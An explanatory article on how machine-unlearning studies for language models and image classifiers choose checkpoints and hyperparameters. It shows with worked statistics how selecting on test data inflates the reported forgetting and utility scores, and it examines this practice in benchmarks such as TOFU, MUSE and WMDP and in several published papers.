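# Choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters in machine unlearning without using the test data

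## What an unlearning run produces and why someone must choose

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data or knowledge. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, but a model that memorised a record can still reproduce it after the company erases the original. Copyright lawsuits over training data have added a commercial reason for unlearning, and some safety researchers use it to remove knowledge that could help an attacker build a weapon. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

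An unlearning method starts from a trained model and a forget set, the examples to remove. It usually also receives a retain set, examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. The surest way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch without those examples. Other methods are compared against this retrained model because the forget set had no influence on it. Retraining a large language model for every deletion request takes too much compute, so most methods instead briefly fine-tune the existing model with a new objective. Benchmark designers can still produce a retrained model for comparison if they introduce the forget set only during fine-tuning. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on both sets, as the starting point for unlearning, and a second copy on the retain set alone, as the retrained model.

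Removing particular examples is a different task from removing knowledge of a subject. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, call the first "fine-grained" and the second "open-ended" unlearning. When a patient asks a hospital to remove her records, the forget set contains everything the model has to forget. When a developer wants a model to lose its knowledge of bioweapons, nobody has a list of the training documents that supplied it, so a model retrained without them is rarely available. The developer instead collects texts that represent the subject, and unlearning succeeds only if the model also fails on questions that don't appear in those texts.

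### Five methods, and why gradient ascent never finishes

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the common objective as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that training tries to make small:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\,[\ell_f(\theta)] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain set}}\,[\ell_r(\theta)]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

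Gradient ascent is the simplest of them and uses no retain loss at all. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer, and gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after question *x*. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 takes the loss from −0.69 to −3.00, and a further cut to 0.005 takes off the same 2.30 again. However far the run has gone, another step still improves the loss.

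The steps do not shrink either. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyze a simple classifier that gives the true label of a forget example the probability *p*. Each step moves the weights for that label by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, so the steps are largest when the model has already stopped predicting the label. They proved that, for logistic regression on forget examples that overlap little, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. The same weights produce all the model's other answers, so the damage to those answers grows along with the forgetting.

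GradDiff (gradient difference) adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to gradient ascent. This loss pulls the model back towards good answers on that set.

NPO (negative preference optimization) replaces the forget loss with one that cannot fall below zero. It compares the current probability of an answer with the original model's and pushes the probability down less strongly as the ratio falls, at a rate that depends on a parameter β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the push weakens slowly. It still has 18% of its initial weight when the answer has become ten billion times less likely, which happens if the model halves its probability on each of 33 tokens. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the setting where gradient ascent drifts in proportion to the number of steps, NPO drifts only with the logarithm of that number.

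SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length instead. Fan and colleagues argue that the comparison makes training focus too much on examples that the original model had barely learned.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. It pushes the activations for forget texts towards a random direction and keeps those for retain texts near their original values.

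### How researchers score the result

Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, usually adjusted so that length alone does not lower the score. ROUGE measures how much wording the model's generated text shares with a reference answer, so it can give a high score to a wrong answer. For example, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the sentence "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and a false version that ends in "Romance". The false version repeats six of the original's eight words, in order, but gets the genre wrong.

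Extraction strength measures how little prompting the model needs to recite an answer. The evaluator gives the model more and more of the true answer until it completes the rest exactly. If a 20-token answer takes five tokens of prompting, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right option first. With four options, guessing gives 25%. A broken model also gets about 25%, which is one reason studies report a utility score alongside accuracy.

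A membership inference attack tests whether an example was in the training data. Models tend to predict their training examples unusually well, and the attack uses this to separate the forget set from similar texts that the model was not trained on. Evaluators report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random forget-set example as more likely to be training data than a random example from the other texts. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack does no better than chance.

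These measures disagree about the same models. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of facts and 30 without it, then checked how well each metric distinguished the two groups. The AUC was 0.79 for ROUGE, 0.82 for answer probability, 0.92 for extraction strength and 0.93 for the Min-K% membership attack. But when they compressed unlearned models to 4-bit precision, which adds no knowledge, Min-K% scored only 0.48 out of 1 for stability, while extraction strength scored 0.95.

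### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning. The forget10 task is to remove 20 authors, or 400 questions, and keep the other 3,600 questions. Smaller tasks remove two or ten authors.

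TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, so it is close to zero if any one of them is. The nine numbers are answer probability, ROUGE and a "truth ratio", each measured on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts. The truth ratio compares the probability of false answers with that of a paraphrased true one. TOFU's forgetting score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the retrained model. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models at the usual threshold.

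Gradient ascent does badly on this scale. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped steeply. The later models had moved further from the forget set than the retrained model, a failure known as over-forgetting. The best stopping time varied between tasks, and they found no pattern in it.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text. One task is to remove BBC news articles and the other the Harry Potter novels. Three scores cover forgetting:

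- verbatim memorisation, the ROUGE overlap when the model continues a passage from the forget set;
- knowledge memorisation, the ROUGE score on questions about the forgotten text;
- privacy leakage, the relative difference between the membership-inference AUC of the unlearned model and that of the retrained model, with zero as the ideal.

Utility is the knowledge score on the retain set.

| Model, MUSE news task | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
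|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, no retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The retrained model never saw the forgotten articles and still scores 33.1 on questions about them, so zero is the wrong target. NPO without a retain loss collapses just as gradient ascent does, so training must still be stopped in time even when the loss is bounded below. The collapse is also fast. Lee and colleagues checked utility after each epoch (a pass through the forget set) and stopped at the first one where it fell below the retrained model's level, but by then utility under gradient ascent had already reached zero.

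In WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the model should forget a subject rather than a list of examples. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which also introduced RMU, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The forgetting score is accuracy on these questions, where lower is better. Two general tests measure utility: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation. In a preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) withhold the questions from the unlearning method and instead use biology papers and passages gathered from GitHub to specify what it should remove.

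Their preprint reports results for CUT, a close relative of RMU. On the model Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An older method, LLMU, lowered MMLU to 45.2% but left biology accuracy at 59.5%, so a method can damage a model without making it forget much of what it was meant to.

### Two hundred and seventy candidates

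Before a run starts, someone has to set its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the weight on the retain loss. One setting of all of them is a configuration. Dorna and colleagues allowed each method 27 tuning trials, and for NPO these were every combination of three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of β. During a run, the software can save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues ran unlearning on TOFU for ten epochs. If a study tries 27 configurations and saves a checkpoint after each of ten epochs, it has 27 × 10 = 270 candidate models for one method. Comparing eight methods would produce 2,160 candidates, but the results table usually has one row per method.

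There is no default rule for choosing which candidate goes in that row. The last checkpoint may be unusable. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after only two epochs. Utility and forget quality also don't move steadily in one direction during a run. With GradDiff on TOFU, utility first fell sharply while forget quality rose, and then utility recovered while forget quality declined. When Zhang and colleagues raised the retain weight for NPO from 0 to 5, utility kept rising, but forget quality improved only up to a weight of about 2 and then fell. Often one candidate forgets more and another keeps more utility. Plotting the best utility reached at each level of forgetting gives a trade-off curve, and a single row in a table is one point on or below it.

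The selection rule is the procedure that picks one configuration and one checkpoint. It typically maximises a selection score, a single number such as the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes the usual practice as training for a fixed budget and then evaluating several saved checkpoints to choose among them, although the paper's own method has a built-in stopping rule.

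### Training, validation and test data on both sides

A selection rule needs data to compute its score. In ordinary machine learning, researchers update the model with training data, choose among candidates with validation data, and use test data only for the final reported scores. Unlearning needs this three-way split twice, because each candidate has both a forgetting score and a utility score.

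| Role | Forget side | Retain side |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The forget set, which drives the unlearning updates | The retain set, where the method uses one |
| Validation data | Other questions or examples about the forgotten material, outside the updates, for comparing candidates | Examples of retained or general knowledge, outside the updates, for comparing candidates |
| Test data | Questions or examples for the final forgetting score only | Questions or examples for the final utility score only, often from a utility benchmark such as MMLU |

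The split is easiest when the target is a category. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, study image classifiers that must forget whole classes. Their forget set holds the training images of those classes, and their "test forget set" holds new images of the same classes. They split the retain data the same way. WMDP also allows a clean split, because its questions are separate from the texts used for unlearning.

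When the goal is to forget particular examples, the forget data is harder to split into validation and test sets. Testing a model on one patient's medical record doesn't show whether it has forgotten another's. In TOFU, the unlearning method trains on the 400 questions of forget10, and the forgetting score uses the same questions. Dorna and colleagues worried that this reuse inflates the results, so they switched to paraphrased questions about the same facts. MUSE is an intermediate case, because the method trains on the raw text and the knowledge score uses questions that GPT-4 wrote from that text. MUSE also has a "holdout" set of texts that the model never saw, but this set is the comparison group for membership inference and isn't used to separate validation from test data.

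Whether questions count as validation or test data depends on how they are used, whatever the file is called. Once someone uses the test questions to pick among 270 candidates, those questions have served as validation data, and the chosen candidate's score on them will tend to overstate its performance.

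## How picking the best test score biases the result

A test contains a limited number of questions, so every score on it includes some luck. A model's true accuracy is the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, and its test error is its actual score minus that true accuracy. If 27 candidates have the same true accuracy, their scores will still differ because their test errors differ. A researcher who reports the highest score therefore reports the true accuracy plus the largest of the 27 test errors.

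### The size of the bias

Let k candidates have the same true accuracy μ, and let s be the standard deviation of their test errors. Assume for now that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Candidate *i* then scores μ + s·zᵢ, where zᵢ is a standard normal number (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,(\mu + s z_i)\Big] = \mu + s\,m_k, \qquad m_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1,\dots,z_k)\big].$$

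The bias is therefore s times m_k, and m_k depends only on the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, work through the case of three equally good options, where m_k is 0.85. Each estimate is right on average, so the bias comes entirely from taking the highest.

When the score is the share of n questions that a model answers correctly, the standard error s is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. For 400 questions and a true accuracy of 30%, s is √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The factor for 27 candidates is about 2.0, so the bias is about 4.6 points, and the researcher should expect to report about 34.6% for a model whose true accuracy is 30%. With only 40 questions, s rises to about 7.2 points and the bias to about 14.5.

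| Candidates | Factor m_k | Bias with 400 questions | Bias with 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.9 points | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 points | 11.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.6 points | 14.5 points |
| 270 | 2.84 | 6.5 points | 20.6 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 27 to 270 adds only 1.9 points on the longer test, but cutting the test to a tenth of its length more than triples the bias.

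The normal distribution is only a rough approximation for short tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions, and gives an example in which the error bars on a 15-question mathematics test shrink to zero width. The error is small here, though. For 27 candidates and 40 questions, an exact calculation using the binomial distribution gives a bias of 14.9 points, compared with 14.5 from the normal approximation.

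Errors of this size occur in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a team that compared checkpoints on 36 questions. When the team retested them on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The team had chosen between neighbouring checkpoints based on score differences smaller than the noise.

### On the forget side, the lowest score wins

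The researcher picks the lowest score on the forget questions, so that score tends to be below the model's true accuracy. If 27 candidates all have a true accuracy of 30% on 400 four-option questions, the lowest score will be about 25.4% on average, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The selected model would seem to have forgotten everything, although its true accuracy is still higher than guessing would give.

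Selecting the highest retain score makes utility look too high, and a rule that combines both sides produces both errors. For example, a rule might maximise the average of forgetting and utility, each measured on 400 questions with independent standard errors of 2.3 points. If it chooses among 27 equally good candidates, the selected one will tend to have benefited from chance on both tests. Its measured forget accuracy will be about 3.2 points too low and its measured utility about 3.2 points too high. Each error is smaller than the 4.6 points expected when selecting on one score alone, but together they make the trade-off look 6.5 points better than it is.

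### Candidates answer the same questions

The calculation so far assumes that each candidate's luck is its own. In fact all the candidates answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy ones, every score rises together, and the order of the candidates stays the same. Let r be the correlation between two candidates' test errors. Each error then has a common part and an individual part:

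$$\varepsilon_i = s\left(\sqrt{r}\;c + \sqrt{1-r}\;u_i\right)$$

Here c is the same for all candidates, uᵢ belongs to candidate *i* alone, and both are standard normal. The common part averages to zero and cannot affect who wins. Only the individual part contributes to the bias, which becomes

$$\text{bias} = s\,\sqrt{1-r}\;m_k.$$

With 27 candidates and 400 questions, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the bias from 4.6 to 3.2 points, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.4. With 40 questions, the bias is 10.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.6 points at 0.9, so a short test remains unreliable even when the candidates are very similar.

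According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), scores on individual questions probably correlate positively even between unrelated models. Checkpoints from one unlearning run start from the same weights, so their scores should correlate more strongly. A researcher can estimate the correlation r between two candidates by counting the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. If these make up a share d of the questions and both candidates have accuracy p, then r = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)). At 30% accuracy and d = 10%, r is about 0.76, which reduces the bias for 27 candidates with this correlation and 400 questions to 2.2 points.

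Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much this sharing matters. Their tool Orcetra, which searches automatically for a good model for a table of data, had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best. They reran the search with validation data and also logged each candidate's test score. Across 58 classification datasets, the best test score among the first 80 candidates was on average 0.27 percentage points higher than the test score of the candidate that the validation data would have picked. A calculation that assumed independent errors had predicted a difference of up to 1.30 percentage points.

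Zhang and Zhao attribute the gap mainly to the shared test rows, but two of their choices also widened it. They approximated the factor m_k by √(2 ln k), which gives 2.72 for 40 candidates, while the exact value is 2.16. They also measured the bias relative to a candidate already chosen well on validation data, whereas the formula gives it relative to the average candidate. The mean is small, but the effect varies a lot between datasets. In a related comparison, selecting on the test data made no difference to the score on two thirds of the datasets but added 3.25 points on one.

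Even a bias of about one point can account for the whole apparent benefit of choosing a checkpoint. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 completed fine-tuning runs of language models, most with 10 or 11 saved checkpoints. They split the test questions into random halves, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which they could not distinguish from zero.

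### When some candidates really are better

Real candidates are rarely all equally good, and this usually makes the bias smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations that the expected disappointment falls as the candidates' true values move apart. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it wins despite the noise in the scores, so its score needs little correction. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) may be an example. The researchers chose among checkpoints using the same prompts that supplied the reported scores. When they repeated the choice on 200 random splits and scored the winner on prompts not used to choose it, the results matched the reported ones in every setting.

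Some candidates in an unlearning experiment have collapsed and others have hardly changed, and neither kind is likely to get the best test score. The bias comes from the smaller group near the top, whose true scores differ by about as much as the noise. Counting all 270 candidates in the formula would therefore overestimate the bias.

Noise can also lead the researcher to choose a worse model. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) calls this over-fitting in model selection. It compares two versions of a simple classifier on 13 datasets. One version has a single hyperparameter that scales all the input features together, and the other has a separate one for each feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect selection it would never do worse. Cawley and Talbot chose the hyperparameters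 by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and scores a model on it. The flexible version usually got the better selection score, but it made more mistakes on the test data for 10 of the 13 datasets, because its extra hyperparameters gave the search more ways to fit noise in the sample. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version had a lower selection error than the simple one (37.0 versus 42.6) but a higher test error (22.8% versus 16.7%).

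The bias does not cancel out when a study compares methods. Cawley and Talbot found that a common but flawed selection procedure helped some classifiers more than others, and that it helped most where the selection score was noisiest. Tuning one unlearning method more thoroughly than another also favors the method tuned more. With 400 questions and independent errors, a method with 27 candidates gains 2.6 points over an equally good method with three.

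### A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing

Luck is only one way in which selection can mislead. A selection rule can also favour candidates that have learned to fail on the exact wording of the test questions while keeping the knowledge behind them. Consider two models that have unlearned the same facts:

| | Accuracy on the test's wording | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
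| Model A | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 22% |

These figures are invented, but suppose they are true accuracies, free of sampling error. A rule that minimises accuracy on the test's wording picks model A, although model B has forgotten more. The formula doesn't help here because it only corrects for sampling error. Thousands of extra questions in the same style would only make the rule more likely to pick A.

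The two faults need different checks. New questions from the same source reveal a lucky score, because the luck doesn't carry over to them. An evaluator can find out whether forgetting depends on wording only by changing the wording, for example by paraphrasing the questions or asking for a written answer instead of a multiple-choice one. Neither check replaces the other. If someone picks the best of 270 candidates on Dorna and colleagues' paraphrased TOFU questions and reports the same scores, the result still has the statistical bias.

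The danger is greatest when the test questions are also the forget set, as in the original TOFU, because candidates can differ in how far forgetting spreads to other phrasings of those questions. Cawley and Talbot describe something similar when they write that hyperparameters keep a partial "memory" of the data used to tune them. But the hyperparameters in their experiments fit random variation in a sample, so their results are evidence about statistical bias and only an analogy for this second fault.

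### Five routes from the test data to the choice

Test-set leakage does not require anyone to train on the test data. A person or a program only has to read a test result before making a decision that affects the final score. In unlearning, this can happen in five ways:

- Someone compares candidates on the final forget questions and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. The model appears to have forgotten more than it has.
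- Someone ranks candidates by their answers to the final retain questions. The model appears to have kept more of the neighbouring knowledge than it has.
- Someone sets a limit on how far a utility benchmark such as MMLU may fall, rejects every candidate that exceeds it, and then reports the same benchmark. A candidate that is slightly too damaged can pass by luck.
- Someone picks the candidate whose test scores come closest to those of a retrained model. The match looks closer than it is. If 27 candidates are all truly 5 points more accurate on the forget questions than the retrained model, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will score within a point of the retrained model's true accuracy on a 400-question test with independent errors.
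- Someone reads the test results, changes the loss function or the range of hyperparameters, and runs the experiment again. The test data then influence which candidates exist at all.

Using the test data for even one small decision can bias the result. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), an experiment on 2,047 datasets used the test data only to decide when to stop training. This raised the AUC by 0.008 on average and inflated it on 76% of the datasets.

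Discarding the winning model and training a new one with the same configuration doesn't fully solve the problem either. Cawley and Talbot tested a version of this practice. They chose two hyperparameters using all the available data, then repeatedly split the data into training and test parts and trained a new model each time. This underestimated the error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, compared with choosing the hyperparameters again within each training part. On a thyroid dataset, the reported error was 3.7% instead of 4.3%.

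### Why repeated redesign is worse than one large search

The formula for the bias assumes that the list of candidates does not depend on the test data. This assumption fails when researchers use earlier test results to design new methods. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much using test data to select features can inflate the test score. They gave each example in an artificial dataset 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout set, which served as the test data. They then measured each feature's correlation with the label on both sets and kept only the features whose correlations had the same sign and were large enough. A classifier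 that combined the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

Picking the best of 10,000 fixed, independent classifiers would have raised the holdout score by only about 1.9 points. At 50% accuracy, a score on 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of half a point, and the factor m_k is about 3.9 for 10,000 candidates. The analyst also made about 10,000 measurements on the holdout set but gained 13 points, because each selected feature had a slight accidental link to the holdout labels and the final classifier combined 500 of these links.

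An unlearning researcher who revises a method a few times makes far fewer decisions than this simulated analyst, so the experiment's 13 points are not an estimate of the bias in a typical study. The experiment does show how quickly small pieces of test information can accumulate. Counting only the candidates in the final search can therefore understate the bias, because the count leaves out every earlier version that the researcher dropped after seeing its test score.

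Dwork and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing a holdout set safely. The researcher can access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, which compares a submitted model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that the scores roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the analyst from over-fitting to the holdout set.

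Unlearning benchmarks are too small for Thresholdout's formal guarantee. For 270 answers that are all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about six million holdout examples, even if no model over-fits its training data. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof allows, and 10,000 examples were enough in their experiment, but that is still 25 times the 400 questions in TOFU's forget10 task. Unlearning would also use up the budget quickly, because scores on the forget set can differ sharply from scores on new questions about the same facts, and each large difference uses part of the budget. Dwork and colleagues write that before Thresholdout, the only known safe approach was to collect a fresh holdout set each time a decision depended on earlier results.

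## How published unlearning studies choose their models

A selection rule can bias a published score if it uses the same data that the study reports results on. Some researchers state in an appendix which data they used for selection and which for reporting. For other studies, the only record is the settings in the released code.

### One setting for every method

A researcher can avoid choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters by fixing the learning rate and number of epochs in advance for every method and reporting the last checkpoint. Maini and colleagues came close to this in the original TOFU experiments, where they limited their main runs to five epochs and plotted scores during training instead of selecting one checkpoint. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared configuration as common practice in text-only unlearning and cites TOFU as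 its example.

If a study fixes one configuration in advance, no candidate can win by luck, but the comparison between methods can still be unfair because methods need different settings. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk. They measured perplexity on the forget set, which is higher when the model finds the text less likely. It was 2.5 before unlearning. After three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 128 with gradient ascent and 7 with NPO. Doubling the learning rate raised the NPO figure to about 10,500. A study that used 10⁻⁵ for both methods would have ranked NPO below gradient ascent on this measure, while a study that chose a learning rate for each method could have reached the opposite conclusion.

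Chew and colleagues work on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Before introducing their own benchmark, GEMMU, they classified eight earlier ones:

| Benchmark | Separate training and test data | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMUBench | Partial | One shared configuration |
| MLLMU-Bench | Partial | One shared configuration |
| FIUBench | No | Set per method |
| CLEAR | No | One shared configuration |
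| PEBench | Partial | Set per method |
| UMU-Bench | No | One shared configuration |
| PULSE | No | Not listed |
| OFFSIDE | No | One shared configuration |

Five of the eight benchmarks have "No" in the middle column because they compute forgetting and retention scores on the same data they use for the unlearning updates. The other three have a partial train-test split. Two of these, MMUBench and PEBench, split the forget set but not the retain set. Five of the eight use the same configuration for all methods, two set hyperparameters for each method, and one does not report its choice.

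The two columns describe separate problems. CLEAR, for example, has no train-test split, so its scores may reflect suppression of the exact training examples. But if its designers fixed the shared configuration in advance, its scores don't have the bias that comes from choosing the best-scoring configuration. FIUBench also has no split, and it sets hyperparameters per method, so its tuning could have used the reported data, though the table doesn't show whether it did. When a paper didn't describe its hyperparameters, Chew and colleagues classified it from its released code, which can show that two methods have different learning rates but not which scores led to them. At least one entry is also uncertain, because their introduction cites PEBench as an example of identical hyperparameters, while their table lists it as setting them per method.

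### Searching for the best reported score

Other researchers search for a good setting for each method and use the scores in their own results table to decide. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, did this on TOFU. Their method, ETW (entropy-guided token weighting), applies the forget loss more strongly to tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next. The idea is that a name or a profession is harder to predict than a word like "the", and that the harder tokens carry the information to remove. They compared ETW with seven other methods and chose the setting for each one by minimising a product:

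$$\text{score} = -\log_{10}(\text{forget quality}) \times \Delta MU$$

Here ΔMU is the percentage of TOFU's utility score that the model lost during unlearning. For ETW on a one-billion-parameter model and the forget10 task, the first factor was 0.49 and the second was 3.47, giving a score of 1.71. The selected NPO model scored 6.84.

The rule uses both the forget set and TOFU's utility questions. Koh and colleagues state that they used the product to select the models in their main results table, which reports the product and both factors. They therefore selected the models and reported their results on the same data.

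ETW also got a wider hyperparameter search. They tuned the weight on the forget loss for every method, but for ETW they also tuned a temperature, which controls how sharply the method distinguishes between tokens. They mostly kept the other methods' remaining hyperparameters at values from earlier work. Some of ETW's lead may therefore be luck, but a second measurement suggests that not all of it is. They compared the probabilities that each unlearned model and the retrained model give to the key words of the forgotten answers. On the one-billion-parameter model, the average difference was 3.3% for ETW and 18.0% for the two next-best methods. This measurement uses the same forget examples, so it isn't a fresh test, but the stated selection rule didn't use it.

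Multiplying the factors also produces misleading scores when one of them changes sign. If utility rises slightly during unlearning, ΔMU is negative and so is the score. Lower scores count as better, so worse forgetting then improves the score. This affected one reported baseline, which applies the forget loss only to nouns. On Llama 2-7B, with 1% of the authors to forget, the selected model had the same forget-quality score and the same privacy leakage (−100) as the model before unlearning. Its utility had risen by 0.28%, so its product was −0.81, which is better than that of any successful model that had lost some utility.

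Koh and colleagues added a filter against extreme models, but the filter as published doesn't match their results. It excludes models whose first factor exceeds 12, yet a baseline in the 5% task has a first factor of 12.88. It also excludes models with a utility loss *below* 50%, which would remove every model in the table and is presumably a slip for "above". Anyone repeating the selection would have to guess which rule they applied.

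Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, used a similar approach for image classifiers. Their method applies unlearning losses to several layers of the network, so that the model loses the forgotten classes from its internal features as well as from its final answers. In the main experiment, a classifier had to forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection. They tuned each of nine baselines "under our evaluation protocol", as their appendix puts it, by choosing the settings with the highest H-Mean. This is the harmonic mean of nine scores:

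- accuracy on the training images and on the test images, each measured separately for forgotten and retained classes (four scores);
- CKA, the similarity between the model's internal features and those of the original model, where lower counts as better;
- IDI, an estimate of how much information about the forgotten classes remains in those features compared with a retrained model;
- the difference from the retrained model in accuracy on three other image collections (three scores).

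The results table reports all nine and the H-Mean. The study therefore used the test images both to make the choice and to compute the reported test accuracies, and it describes no separate validation images.

Chance probably had little effect here. ImageNet's standard evaluation split has 50 images per class, which gives 45,000 images for the retained classes and a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Across seven settings, the H-Mean of the study's own method ranged from 78.7 to 85.8, and the main table uses the highest. Even the lowest is well above the best baseline's 70.7, so the choice among these seven settings doesn't explain why the method came first.

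The definition of the H-Mean has a larger effect. The retrained model's features are still quite similar to the original's, with a CKA of 86, while the Erase at the Core model has a CKA of 39. Because the H-Mean keeps rising as similarity to the original falls, the retrained model's published scores give an H-Mean of only about 57, compared with 85.8 for the Erase at the Core model. A search for the highest H-Mean can therefore favour models that differ more from the original than the retrained model does, even if the test set is large enough to remove all sampling error.

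### The strongest forgetting among models that still work

Instead of combining forgetting and utility in one number, a rule can set a limit on damage and then choose the strongest forgetting within it. Maharjan and Liu used such a rule to prepare models for their benchmark, which tests whether a model can still connect facts about a person when the question leaves out the person's name. Their forget set has 300 question-and-answer pairs about Musk. They tried three methods on two models with learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, for up to three epochs, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They then chose one checkpoint per method and model in three steps:

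1. Reject any checkpoint that still produces Musk's name when asked directly about the forget set.
2. Reject any checkpoint that has collapsed. A model fails this step if it writes repetitive punctuation, for example, or if its perplexity on the utility data exceeds a "soft threshold" of 100.
3. Of those left, take the one with the highest perplexity on the forget set.

The results table repeats the forget and utility perplexities of the chosen checkpoints, so these two columns report results on the same data used for selection. The study's main conclusion depends on the questions without names, which the stated selection rule doesn't use.

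The candidates differ far too much for sampling error to matter. The harder question is who counts as collapsed. These are the leading candidates for Qwen3-8B with two of the methods, GradDiff and NPO, each combined with a retain loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's:

| Method | Learning rate | Epoch | Forget perplexity | Utility perplexity | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
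| GradDiff | 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 70 | 11.6 | Yes |
| GradDiff | 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 4,472 | 13.7 | No |
| NPO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 2,531 | 34.2 | Yes |
| NPO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 10,475 | 45.0 | No |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 4,346 | 42.6 | No |

All five are well below the limit of 100, yet neither chosen checkpoint has the highest forget perplexity. The same happened with GradDiff on the second model, Llama-3-8B. Maharjan and Liu probably rejected the other checkpoints because of how the checkpoints' text read. They give no score for that check, so another researcher couldn't repeat the choice from the published numbers.

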